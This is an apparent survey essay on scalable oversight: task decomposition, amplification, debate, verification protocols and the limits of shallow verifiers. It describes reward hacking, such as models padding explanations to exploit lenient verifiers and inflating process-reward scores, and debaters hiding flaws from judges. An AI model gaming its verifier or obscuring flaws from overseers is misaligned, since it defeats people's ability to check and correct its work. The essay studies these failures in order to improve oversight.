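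A developer could test this explanation by having experts find the errors in a sample of solutions to hard problems and sort them by kind. If the overseer catches familiar kinds as often as it does on easy problems but misses unfamiliar ones, a few labeled examples of the unfamiliar kinds may be enough to fix it. If it also misses familiar kinds, the explanation is wrong for that overseer, and something else about the harder problems is causing the misses. The experts must be able to check the solutions themselves, so the test only works on problems a little harder than those in the easy training set.

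## Dividing a deep problem so that each judgment is shallow

An overseer does not have to generalize to greater depth if it only answers questions at depths where it has been checked. If supervisors trust it on chains of up to four steps, they could split a forty-step solution into claims that each take four steps or fewer to judge. This works only if someone can find a good split and a mistake anywhere in the solution shows up in at least one of the small judgments.

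### The running example as a tree of claims

The flawed solution to (((2+3)×4)−6)×2 reaches 32 instead of 28. The solver can present it as a series of claims, each supported by a simpler one. The judge sees one claim at a time and assumes that the claim supporting it is true.

| Claim | Supporting claim | What the judge checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole expression is 32 | ((2+3)×4)−6 is 16 | 16×2=32 | right |
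| ((2+3)×4)−6 is 16 | (2+3)×4 is 20 | 20−6=16 | wrong |
| (2+3)×4 is 20 | 2+3 is 5 | 5×4=20 | right |
| 2+3 is 5 | none | 2+3=5 | right |

The solver can split a forty-step solution in half by stating the value after step 20. This gives one claim about the first twenty steps and another about the last twenty, and the judge only has to confirm that the two fit together. Six rounds of halving reduce the solution to single steps, and every check along the way has depth 1.

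Checking the whole tree takes 79 judgments, 40 of single steps and 39 of how two halves fit together, and errors can add up across them. But if someone points out the faulty half each time, the judge reaches the mistake after six judgments of how halves fit together and one of a single step. Iterated amplification trains a model on answers built up from the bottom of the tree, while debate relies on an opponent to choose one path down it.

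### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) train a model with an overseer who can split a question into subquestions and combine their answers, but cannot answer the whole question alone. The overseer asks the model several subquestions and combines its replies into an answer, which the model then learns to give directly.

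At first the model's replies are random, so the overseer can only answer questions that need no help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the overseer can use its replies to answer questions one level deeper, which the model learns next. To save the overseer's time, a second model learns to imitate how the overseer splits questions and combines the replies, and it produces the training data.

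One of the five test tasks starts with a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item. The model has to find where an item ends up after, say, 40 applications of the rule. The overseer asks where the item ends up after 20 applications, then where the resulting item ends up after another 20. The same split reduces 20 to 10 and 10 to 5, and the overseer can look up a single application directly. The other four tasks are evaluating a variable defined through a sequence of 64 assignments, adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding which tree in a forest a point belongs to.

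The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the right answers, though with about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of right answers, while amplification used 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the overseer. Amplification needed so few because learning to split a question is much easier than learning to answer it.

Dividing a deep problem is an alternative to generalizing from shallow ones, because the model gets labels at every depth. The accuracy of those labels depends on the model's answers one level down. Christiano and colleagues found that the combined answers at each depth were slightly less accurate than the model's own answers at the depth below, because several of those had to be right at once. Some of the splits guarded against such errors. In the network task, for example, the overseer gave no answer if the model's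 suggested next point was not connected to the current one.

The overseer in these experiments was a program that always split the question correctly and always received the right answer when it looked up a basic fact. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The trained model also answers directly, without producing the tree of subquestions, so a person who doubts its answer to a deep question has to split the question again to check it.

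### Recursive debate and arguments with hidden flaws

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, gives the solver an opponent so that nobody has to check the whole tree. One model makes a claim and divides it into subclaims. The other picks a subclaim to challenge as false, the first model divides that one, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. In the arithmetic example, the opponent would pick "((2+3)×4)−6 is 16" and then "20−6=16".

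This works if the opponent can find the false part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses factoring to show how it can fail. Let x be the product of two large random primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer.

A dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. The opponent can't say which without finding a factor, and nobody can do that quickly. If the opponent guesses, it will probably pick an interval that has no factor, and the judge will find nothing wrong there.

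This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The dishonest debater has turned an easy question into hard ones, and does not need to know where the flaw is either. An honest debater's long, correct argument looks similar to the judge, because every part the judge examines is right and the opponent insists that the mistake must be elsewhere. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, and that it also affects amplification, where the overseer may ask subquestions that the model cannot answer.

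The chance of finding a flaw by guessing falls exponentially as the tree gets deeper. With ten subclaims per round, six rounds and a single flaw at the bottom, a random path reaches the flaw once in a million debates on average. Obfuscation requires subproblems that are hard for the debaters themselves, so it does not work in plain arithmetic, where an opponent that can recalculate the intermediate values can always find the faulty half.

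### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by no longer requiring the opponent to find the flaw. A *prover* divides the claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives each one a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and must say whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

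In the factoring example, assume that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor. The estimator can treat exactly one claim as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but there is no chance that all ten are true, which is consistent with x not being prime. Suppose the prover picks an interval at random and objects that 90% is too low, and a judge settles the matter immediately. The prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. To profit, it would have to predict the factor's location better than the estimator does.

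In the full method, the prover divides the chosen interval again, and the estimator's new probabilities have to be consistent with its earlier 90%. The prover can earn a reward in each round by correctly predicting the direction of any inconsistency. A person's judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities only in the last round.

The guarantee against false claims holds on average over the questions, even when the prover's subclaims are too hard for either side to answer. The guarantee that a true claim can win needs two further conditions. First, the prover must be able to answer every subquestion in its own argument correctly. Second, the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the sub-answers have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most

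ρ × ε,

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

A chain of reasoning is much less stable. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, each part can have a 10% chance of being false while the conclusion is certain to be false, as in the factoring example. For such an argument, ρ equals the number of parts.

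The value of ρ matters more with every round. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of division, and developers need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal. With six rounds and ten parts per round, they need about 4,000 debates if ρ is 4. If every part is essential, ρ is 10 and they need a million, as many as guessing would require. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their method may reject correct arguments of this kind. They suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

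The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody can run it and training would have to find such an estimator another way. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the general guarantee is practical only when each round has a few subclaims.

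The result is about incentives and does not guarantee that the judge reaches the right verdict in every debate. The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of the separate probability of each subclaim.

### Checking a single model

Debate also needs a suitable opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the two models may differ in ability and that both may be untruthful. Their protocols use one untrusted model, again called the prover, and a verifier with far less computing power. The computation can query an *oracle*, which stands for any source of answers that nobody can reduce to a formula, such as human judgment.

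Their main condition is that the computation is *robust*: its result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The simplest of their protocols for this case has four steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle and its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, so that it cannot alter the record later.
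3. It gives a cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them with the oracle.

If at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the result is still right because the computation is robust. If more are wrong, the chance that 2/ε spot checks all miss them is below (1−ε)^(2/ε), or about 14%, and further checks reduce it. For a computation that tolerates 1% wrong answers, 200 human judgments are enough for this level of confidence, whether the record contains ten thousand answers or ten million.

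The proof in the third step covers everything except the oracle's answers, so a long chain of ordinary arithmetic needs no human judgments. Chains are difficult when each human judgment depends on earlier ones, because one wrong answer can change all the questions that follow, and a robust computation must still reach the same result. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol of this kind can work for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

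Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, may make many natural tasks robust. Simple repetition does not make a task robust against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose a conclusion depends on all of 1,000 judgments being right, and the computation uses the majority of five answers for each. The prover can reverse the conclusion by falsifying three of the five answers for a single judgment. The computation tolerates only 2 wrong answers in 5,000, so the formula 2/ε gives 5,000 checks, as many as there are answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to make the idea of redundancy precise.

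A follow-up paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), reduces the work of checking by using a developer's ability to restore a model to an earlier saved state. The verifier asks about one entry in the record, rewinds the model and asks about another, so the model cannot adapt its answer to one question based on the others. Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint, but it fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier does not reset.

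In a test with a small image classifier as the oracle, the verifier made about 76 queries, even when the computation made 67 million. The verifier was faster than the computation only when the latter made more than about seven million queries. Guan and colleagues set the chance of accepting a wrong result at about one in a trillion. Seventy-six random checks can achieve that only if the computation's result stays correct when roughly 30% of the oracle's answers are wrong, which would not be true of a chain in which every step is essential.

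A more basic limit is that the verifier must already have a description of the computation. The supervisor knows exactly which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, and lacks only the time to do it. Chen and colleagues list the case where nobody knows how to perform the task as an open problem. That case includes a supervisor who can check four-step proofs but has no plan for a forty-step one.

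### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tried to make judgments easier without splitting the problem. They recruited 32 graduates to work on multiple-choice questions in stages. Some wrote solutions. Others read two solutions to a question, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next stage, people read the two solutions and two critiques, then gave their own answer.

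On 64 mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, accuracy rose from 66% for solutions to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. One more stage raised it to 94%, a difference of two questions. Wen and colleagues conclude that judging a critique is easier than writing one, partly because the critique already identifies the important steps.

Another explanation is that people at later stages had more information, since someone judging two critiques could draw on the work of four other people. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each stage with majority votes that took about the same total effort, such as a vote among five separate solutions.

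| Questions | One solution | Vote among solutions | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Gaokao Chinese | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| College English | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service examination | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Each subject had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points. In mathematics, voting among solutions accounts for nearly two thirds of the rise from 66% to 91%, and the rest amounts to about six questions. Critiques of critiques beat a vote among solutions in all five subjects, but they beat a vote among first critiques by at most 4 points, and in three subjects the difference was 1 point or less.

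In mathematics, a second baseline, a simple vote among the two solutions and two critiques that each judge read, would have scored 81%, about ten points below the judges. The judges must therefore sometimes have recognized the better argument when the vote was tied or favored the wrong answer. This still does not show that the critiques made judging easier, because neither baseline had a person read five separate solutions and choose among them.

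The timing results are also mixed. In mathematics, people spent slightly longer on critiques of critiques than on solutions (15.5 minutes compared with 14.6), but in Chinese they spent much less time (10.3 compared with 17.8). Accumulated information explains most of the gain in mathematics, and easier judgment may explain some of the rest.

The results are more relevant to oversight when the model is better than the people judging it. On harder Gaokao questions, people working alone were right 44% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B was right 63%. People who read the model's solutions reached 69%, and those who also read its critiques reached 70%. Adding its critiques of critiques lowered this to 66%. This last stage helped in only one of the four combinations of model and subject that Wen and colleagues tested.

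Models were much weaker than people as critics. Qwen2.5-14B, on questions it often got wrong, reached the right answer 56% of the time when it saw one right and one wrong solution, and 1% of the time when both were wrong. Adding critiques of critiques barely changed either figure, so for this model the extra stages mostly failed to correct mistakes that the solutions shared.

Wen and colleagues did not vary compositional depth. In their method, every judge also sees the whole question and has more to read at each successive stage, so a judge who finds no mistake reported in the critiques still has a deep solution to check.

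### Whether the parts add up to the whole

Even when the parts are small, someone has to judge whether together they establish the original claim. In the factoring example, a dishonest debater could leave the factor in a gap between two intervals. All ten claims would then be true, but the conclusion would be false. A judge can find this gap by comparing the ends of the intervals, but a gap in a research argument may be as hard to find as the answer itself.

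The methods for dividing problems largely take this judgment for granted. Christiano and colleagues programmed the correct way to combine sub-answers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumed that everyone shares a fixed rule for combining them, and Chen and colleagues gave the verifier the whole plan. As a realistic case, Christiano and colleagues describe comparing two designs for a public transport system on usefulness, cost and risk. Even with perfect answers on all three, someone has to decide how much each matters and whether the list is missing anything.

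*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) gives an example of sound checks failing for this reason. A language model divided mathematics problems into parts, solved the parts and combined the results, while a program checked the parts using exact algebra. The checker was right on all 42 of its own test cases. The full system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, whereas the same kind of model working alone solved all 20 every time.

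Yin attributes the failures to what the checker received. Sometimes the model divided the problem wrongly, so the checker correctly confirmed answers to the wrong subproblems. Sometimes the parts were right but the model changed the result when it combined them. In one case it gave the range as −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and only a separate check of the final answer caught the error. The model could also state the condition for the checker to test, so a wrong condition would pass unnoticed.

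The checker also missed omissions. One problem had two solutions, a=0 and a=2, but the model proposed only a=2. The checker confirmed that 2 worked by substituting it into the problem, but did not look for other solutions. The earlier example with a squared expression had the same flaw, a missing x=−5. Dividing the solution into smaller steps would not reveal this kind of omission.

Yin's remedy was to have the program compute all the solutions and compare them with the model's answer. That works for equations that a program can solve completely. Yin points out that formal proof leaves a similar gap. A proof checker can confirm that a statement follows from its premises, but when a model wrote the statement, someone still has to judge whether it expresses the original problem and covers every case.

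The experiment is small, and the model had no room to improve on problems it could already solve alone. It shows that dividing a problem can introduce mistakes that correct checks of the parts will miss, but a fair test of the benefits would need problems too deep for the model to solve without dividing them. Such a test should include some faulty splits in which every part is true, and measure how often the judge notices the fault as the problems get deeper.

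## Selecting and training with a verifier beyond its checked depth

A verifier's accuracy at a new depth is an average over every solution in a test, but developers use only the solutions it accepts or the one it scores highest. Errors that the verifier fails to recognize are overrepresented among these selected solutions.

Suppose a solver gets each step right 90% of the time, and that at every depth the verifier rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 5% of incorrect ones.

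| Depth | Right solutions | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 59% | 1.7% | 97% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 44% |

The verifier's accuracy rises from 92% to 95% as wrong solutions become more common, but more than half of the deep solutions it accepts are wrong.

Drawing more samples does not help. If the developer keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a result, that result is still right only 44% of the time at depth 30. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances limit accuracy in this way however much compute is used. In their programming experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten once they included a penalty for accepting a wrong program.

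### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N selection depends on how well the verifier's scores track quality among solutions to the same problem. A verifier that only distinguishes easy problems from hard ones may look accurate across a whole test, but it cannot help choose between two solutions to one problem.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a simple model of the gain from selection. Let P be a solution's score and G its true quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and let ρ be their correlation. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, then

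G = ρP + √(1−ρ²) × Z,

where Z is the part of quality that the score does not reflect. Choosing the highest P leaves Z at zero on average, so the expected quality of the chosen solution is

ρ × (the expected highest score among N).

A verifier with a correlation of 0.5 should therefore give half the gain of a perfect one. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates, it gave 50.2%.

Reddy and Karmakar did not vary depth, but their formula can be used to calculate how much less selection would help if the correlation fell with depth. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is 0.8 at the checked depth and 0.4 at a greater one, the gain from 16 candidates falls from 1.41 to 0.71. Restoring the gain to 1.41 at the greater depth would take nearly 2,900 candidates. Selection would give no gain at a correlation of zero, however many candidates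 there were, and would make the results worse at a negative correlation.

Real verifiers can do worse than this model predicts because their errors are not random. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests, a verifier chose among short programs by surface features, without running them. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with true quality, but with 4,096 candidates its choices were only 32% as good as a perfect verifier's. In a smaller test, the quality of the chosen program peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell almost to the level of a random choice.

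The correlation can also underestimate how well a verifier selects solutions. An AI judge whose scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with test results still achieved 74% of a perfect verifier's result with 32 candidates, because it usually ranked good programs near the top. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so Reddy and Karmakar replaced the ordinary correlation with a rank-based one, which predicted the judge's results with a median error of 4%. Developers should therefore measure how well an overseer ranks solutions at each depth, especially the highest-scoring ones.

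### Training against the score

Unlike selection, reinforcement learning changes the solver to produce more of whatever scores well. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained solvers only on the scores of process reward models, which rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%.

A verifier's error rate can rise during training even if the verifier doesn't change. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical questions with a verifier that checked answers against lists of criteria. The rate at which it wrongly gave credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, with similar results for solvers of three sizes. The solver's true performance peaked at step 200. With a stronger verifier, performance was still improving when training ended.

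Studies like these usually estimate true quality using another model or a limited set of tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task where a program can compute quality exactly. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing features such as the user's role or the tool involved. The ten features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for the program to list every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The exact score is higher when the model cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

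They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this exact score and against several flawed versions of it. The model started at 0.73. Where the last column has two figures, they come from separate runs.

| What the verifier checks | Usual error | Pairs ranked wrongly before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, exactly | none | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Whether the cited features settle the decision | over-rates | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
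| Whether any necessary feature is missing | over-rates | 13% | 0.69 |
| Everything, but misreads 15% of features | under-rates | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Only whether the stated decision is right | over-rates | 50% | 0.71 |

The model learned to exploit the second verifier by padding its explanations. Citing every feature always settles the decision, so late in training the model cited eight features where three were enough. With the last verifier, nearly every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

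Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that verifiers are more dangerous when they err by accepting than when they err by rejecting. A lenient verifier can reward a bad habit that the model can learn, while a harsh one mostly wastes good examples. Per unit of wrong ranking that reached the model in training, over-rating was 2.3 times as harmful as under-rating in the original runs (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3) and 3.2 times as harmful in a second implementation (1.0 to 10.5).

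Misreading 15% of features lowered the final score about as much as rewarding padding did. The two errors differ more clearly in what a developer would notice. In one run, the verifier that rewarded padding reported a score of 0.94 when the true score was 0.67, whereas the noisy verifier reported a score below the true one.

The researchers mainly recommend auditing a verifier before training against it. The audit uses explanations of known quality, including padded and incomplete ones, to measure how often the verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher and whether its ratings are too high or too low on average. It needs no training run. In one case, the audit was a better guide than the researchers' expectations. They thought an AI judge would be exploited, but the audit found few ranking errors, and the model trained against that judge reached 0.87. They also recommend choosing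 a harsh verifier over a lenient one when neither is accurate, and penalizing padding explicitly.

Arunkumar and colleagues describe substantial limits to the study. It covers one kind of task and models of about 4 billion parameters, and several results come from single runs. The verifier that rewarded padding did harm in all ten repeat runs, but the loss was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and they could not explain the difference. The task also isn't deep. An auditor of forty-step solutions would need examples of known quality at that depth, which a supervisor lacks.

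### When a perfect checker is not enough

A solver may not learn to produce deep solutions even with perfect oversight of them. Ma and Anand tested this in the grid-transformation language described earlier, where a program can check any answer exactly. They took a model fine-tuned on 450 one-step and 100 two-step examples and trained it with reinforcement learning on three-step problems alone. A solution earned a reward only if it produced the right output on every hidden test grid.

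After 150 training steps, the share of three-step problems solved within 64 attempts went from 1.0% to 1.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the change is −0.6 to +1.2 percentage points. By comparison, adding 100 worked three-step examples to the original fine-tuning raised the share to 3.2%, and adding 250 raised it to 9.2%.

At most one attempt in 2,048 succeeded, so there was almost nothing for the checker to reward. The training method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem and gives a training signal only when their rewards differ. If one attempt in 4,000 succeeds, a group of 64 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time.

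Ma and Anand also tried giving partial credit when part of a program computed a correct intermediate result. On problems of two or more steps, the model learned to earn this credit in 36% of attempts, up from 18%, but its success on whole problems did not clearly improve. The change was +0.6 points on two-step problems (−2.4 to +3.6) and +0.8 points on three-step problems (0.0 to +1.8).

These are single runs, and the partial credit came from an exact comparison with a known solution. Ma and Anand did not test learned process reward models, so a good one might still help. They also note that studies with more positive results used skills already covered in pretraining, whereas the grid language was not.

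In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model that was already good at mathematics. They trained it on 256 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts at each, rewarding correct final answers. They also tested whether adding easier problems would teach it skills it could use on the hard ones. The table shows its results on the hard problems.

| Training problems | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
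|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| 256 hard, with and without hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard, with and without hints, 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Accurate rewards helped here, unlike in the grid language or in Sun and colleagues' work on competition mathematics. But adding easy problems worsened results on hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems where it already earns rewards, which hinders progress on others. Easy problems also take up part of the training, but that alone would only slow progress on hard problems, whereas in these runs progress levelled off early.

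The hints were the opening lines of a known solution, just long enough for the model to succeed at least once where possible. The model wrote the rest, and what it learned carried over to the same problems without hints. A supervisor without solutions at the greater depth cannot use this method. These problems also count as hard because the model often fails them, which need not mean they are deeper.

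### Combining cheap and expensive checks

Supervisors can often check a few deep solutions at great expense, for example by paying an expert to work through them or by running an experiment. They then have to decide which solutions to check.

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) set two thresholds on a verifier's score. The system accepts solutions above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest for a more resource-intensive check. It also sends a small random share of the solutions outside the thresholds, because otherwise the system could never correct a verifier that became confidently wrong. After each of these checks, the system adjusts the thresholds to keep the rates of false acceptance and false rejection near chosen targets, giving more weight to results from the kinds of cases it rarely checks.

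On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every move with the resource-intensive verifier solved 44.2% of puzzles, using an average of 5.3 such checks per puzzle. The two-threshold rule solved 43.1% with 2.9 resource-intensive checks, and the lightweight verifier alone solved 33.6%. The saving was smaller on the hardest competition mathematics, where the lightweight verifier's scores were less decisive. The rule reached 60% accuracy with 2 resource-intensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks without it.

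The rule provably keeps error rates close to their targets, whatever problems arrive and however inaccurate the weaker verifier is, but only on average over all problems. Suppose the target for false acceptance is 5%, and nine in ten wrong solutions are shallow. The system could accept 2% of the shallow ones and 32% of the deep ones and still meet its target.

Separate thresholds for each depth would fix this, but each would need its own resource-intensive checks. If the system checks one confident case in ten, the proof requires about 35,000 wrong solutions at a given depth to bring its main allowance for chance down to five percentage points. In the experiments, error rates settled near their targets much sooner than this worst-case bound suggests. Kiyani and colleagues leave problem-dependent thresholds to future work.

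Checks that take more compute can also improve a verifier that takes less. Reddy and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs, using a simple reward model that scored the programs without running them. In some runs, they updated the reward model every 25 steps with new labels for 10% of the latest programs.

| Source of reward | Final score from that source | Final true score |
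|---|---|---|
| Reward model, never updated | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Reward model, updated with an AI judge's labels | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Reward model, updated by running programs | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Running every program | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without updates, the true score rose to 0.62 and then collapsed, while the reward model's score kept climbing. Running a tenth of the programs prevented most of the damage. The checks were much less useful as a warning, because the size of the reward model's errors on the checked programs did not predict how badly it was over-rating the solver's work at the time. These results come from single runs.

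It is less clear which solutions to check. Checking those the verifier scores highest should reveal the errors most likely to be selected. In a synthetic test, 300 labels on top-scored programs improved a verifier more than 3,000 labels on random ones. This advantage disappeared on real programming problems, where one verifier was used for all of them, and Reddy and Karmakar could not explain why.

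Recalibrating the verifier by lowering all its scores leaves their ranking unchanged, so best-of-N still chooses the same solution. To change the choice, the update has to train the verifier to detect particular mistakes.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a way to measure a verifier's errors and then decide how to divide a budget between writing more solutions and checking them more often. If the measurements come only from shallow problems, the resulting division will be wrong for deeper problems where the error rates differ.

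### Why a shallow audit cannot certify deeper use

Success on one set of problems may not predict success on another, even when the depth is the same. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) had a verifier pick the best and worst of four answers to questions about images, then trained a model to prefer the best to the worst. On one benchmark, this raised accuracy on new questions by 8 percentage points. On a second, across six combinations of model and verifier, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points on training questions but fell by an average of 1.4 points on new ones.

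Keeping only the pairs in which the verifier was very confident about which answer was better turned the average loss into a gain of 1.0 point. Training on correctly ordered pairs gained only 0.8 points on new questions, so verifier errors did not cause most of the remaining difficulty.

The problem is worse for depth. If a verifier again checks only the first four steps of a solution, and the solver gets each step right 90% of the time, then every solution the verifier accepts is right at depth 4, but only 66% are right at depth 8 and 2% at depth 40. Best-of-N cannot raise these percentages, because the verifier accepts every solution whose first four steps are right. Training against it would reward the solver only for getting those four steps right.

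An audit at depth 4 would find no fault with this verifier, however large the audit. If the verifier rejected all of 300 wrong solutions at that depth, the auditor could be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of such solutions, but would learn nothing about how it handles errors at step 20. One forty-step solution with its first error at step 20 would expose the fault. If another verifier rejected all of 30 such solutions, the auditor could be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 10% of solutions with late errors.

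A small audit at the depth where the verifier will be used is therefore more useful than a large one at a shallower depth. The audit should include solutions that the verifier accepted or ranked first, since the developer will rely on those, and late in training it should use the solver's latest work. The developer can then train the verifier on the audit's labels. Adding hard examples to the verifier's training data made a large difference in Yue and Qu's geometry experiment. This all requires some way to check a few solutions at that depth, even if it is slow or expensive.
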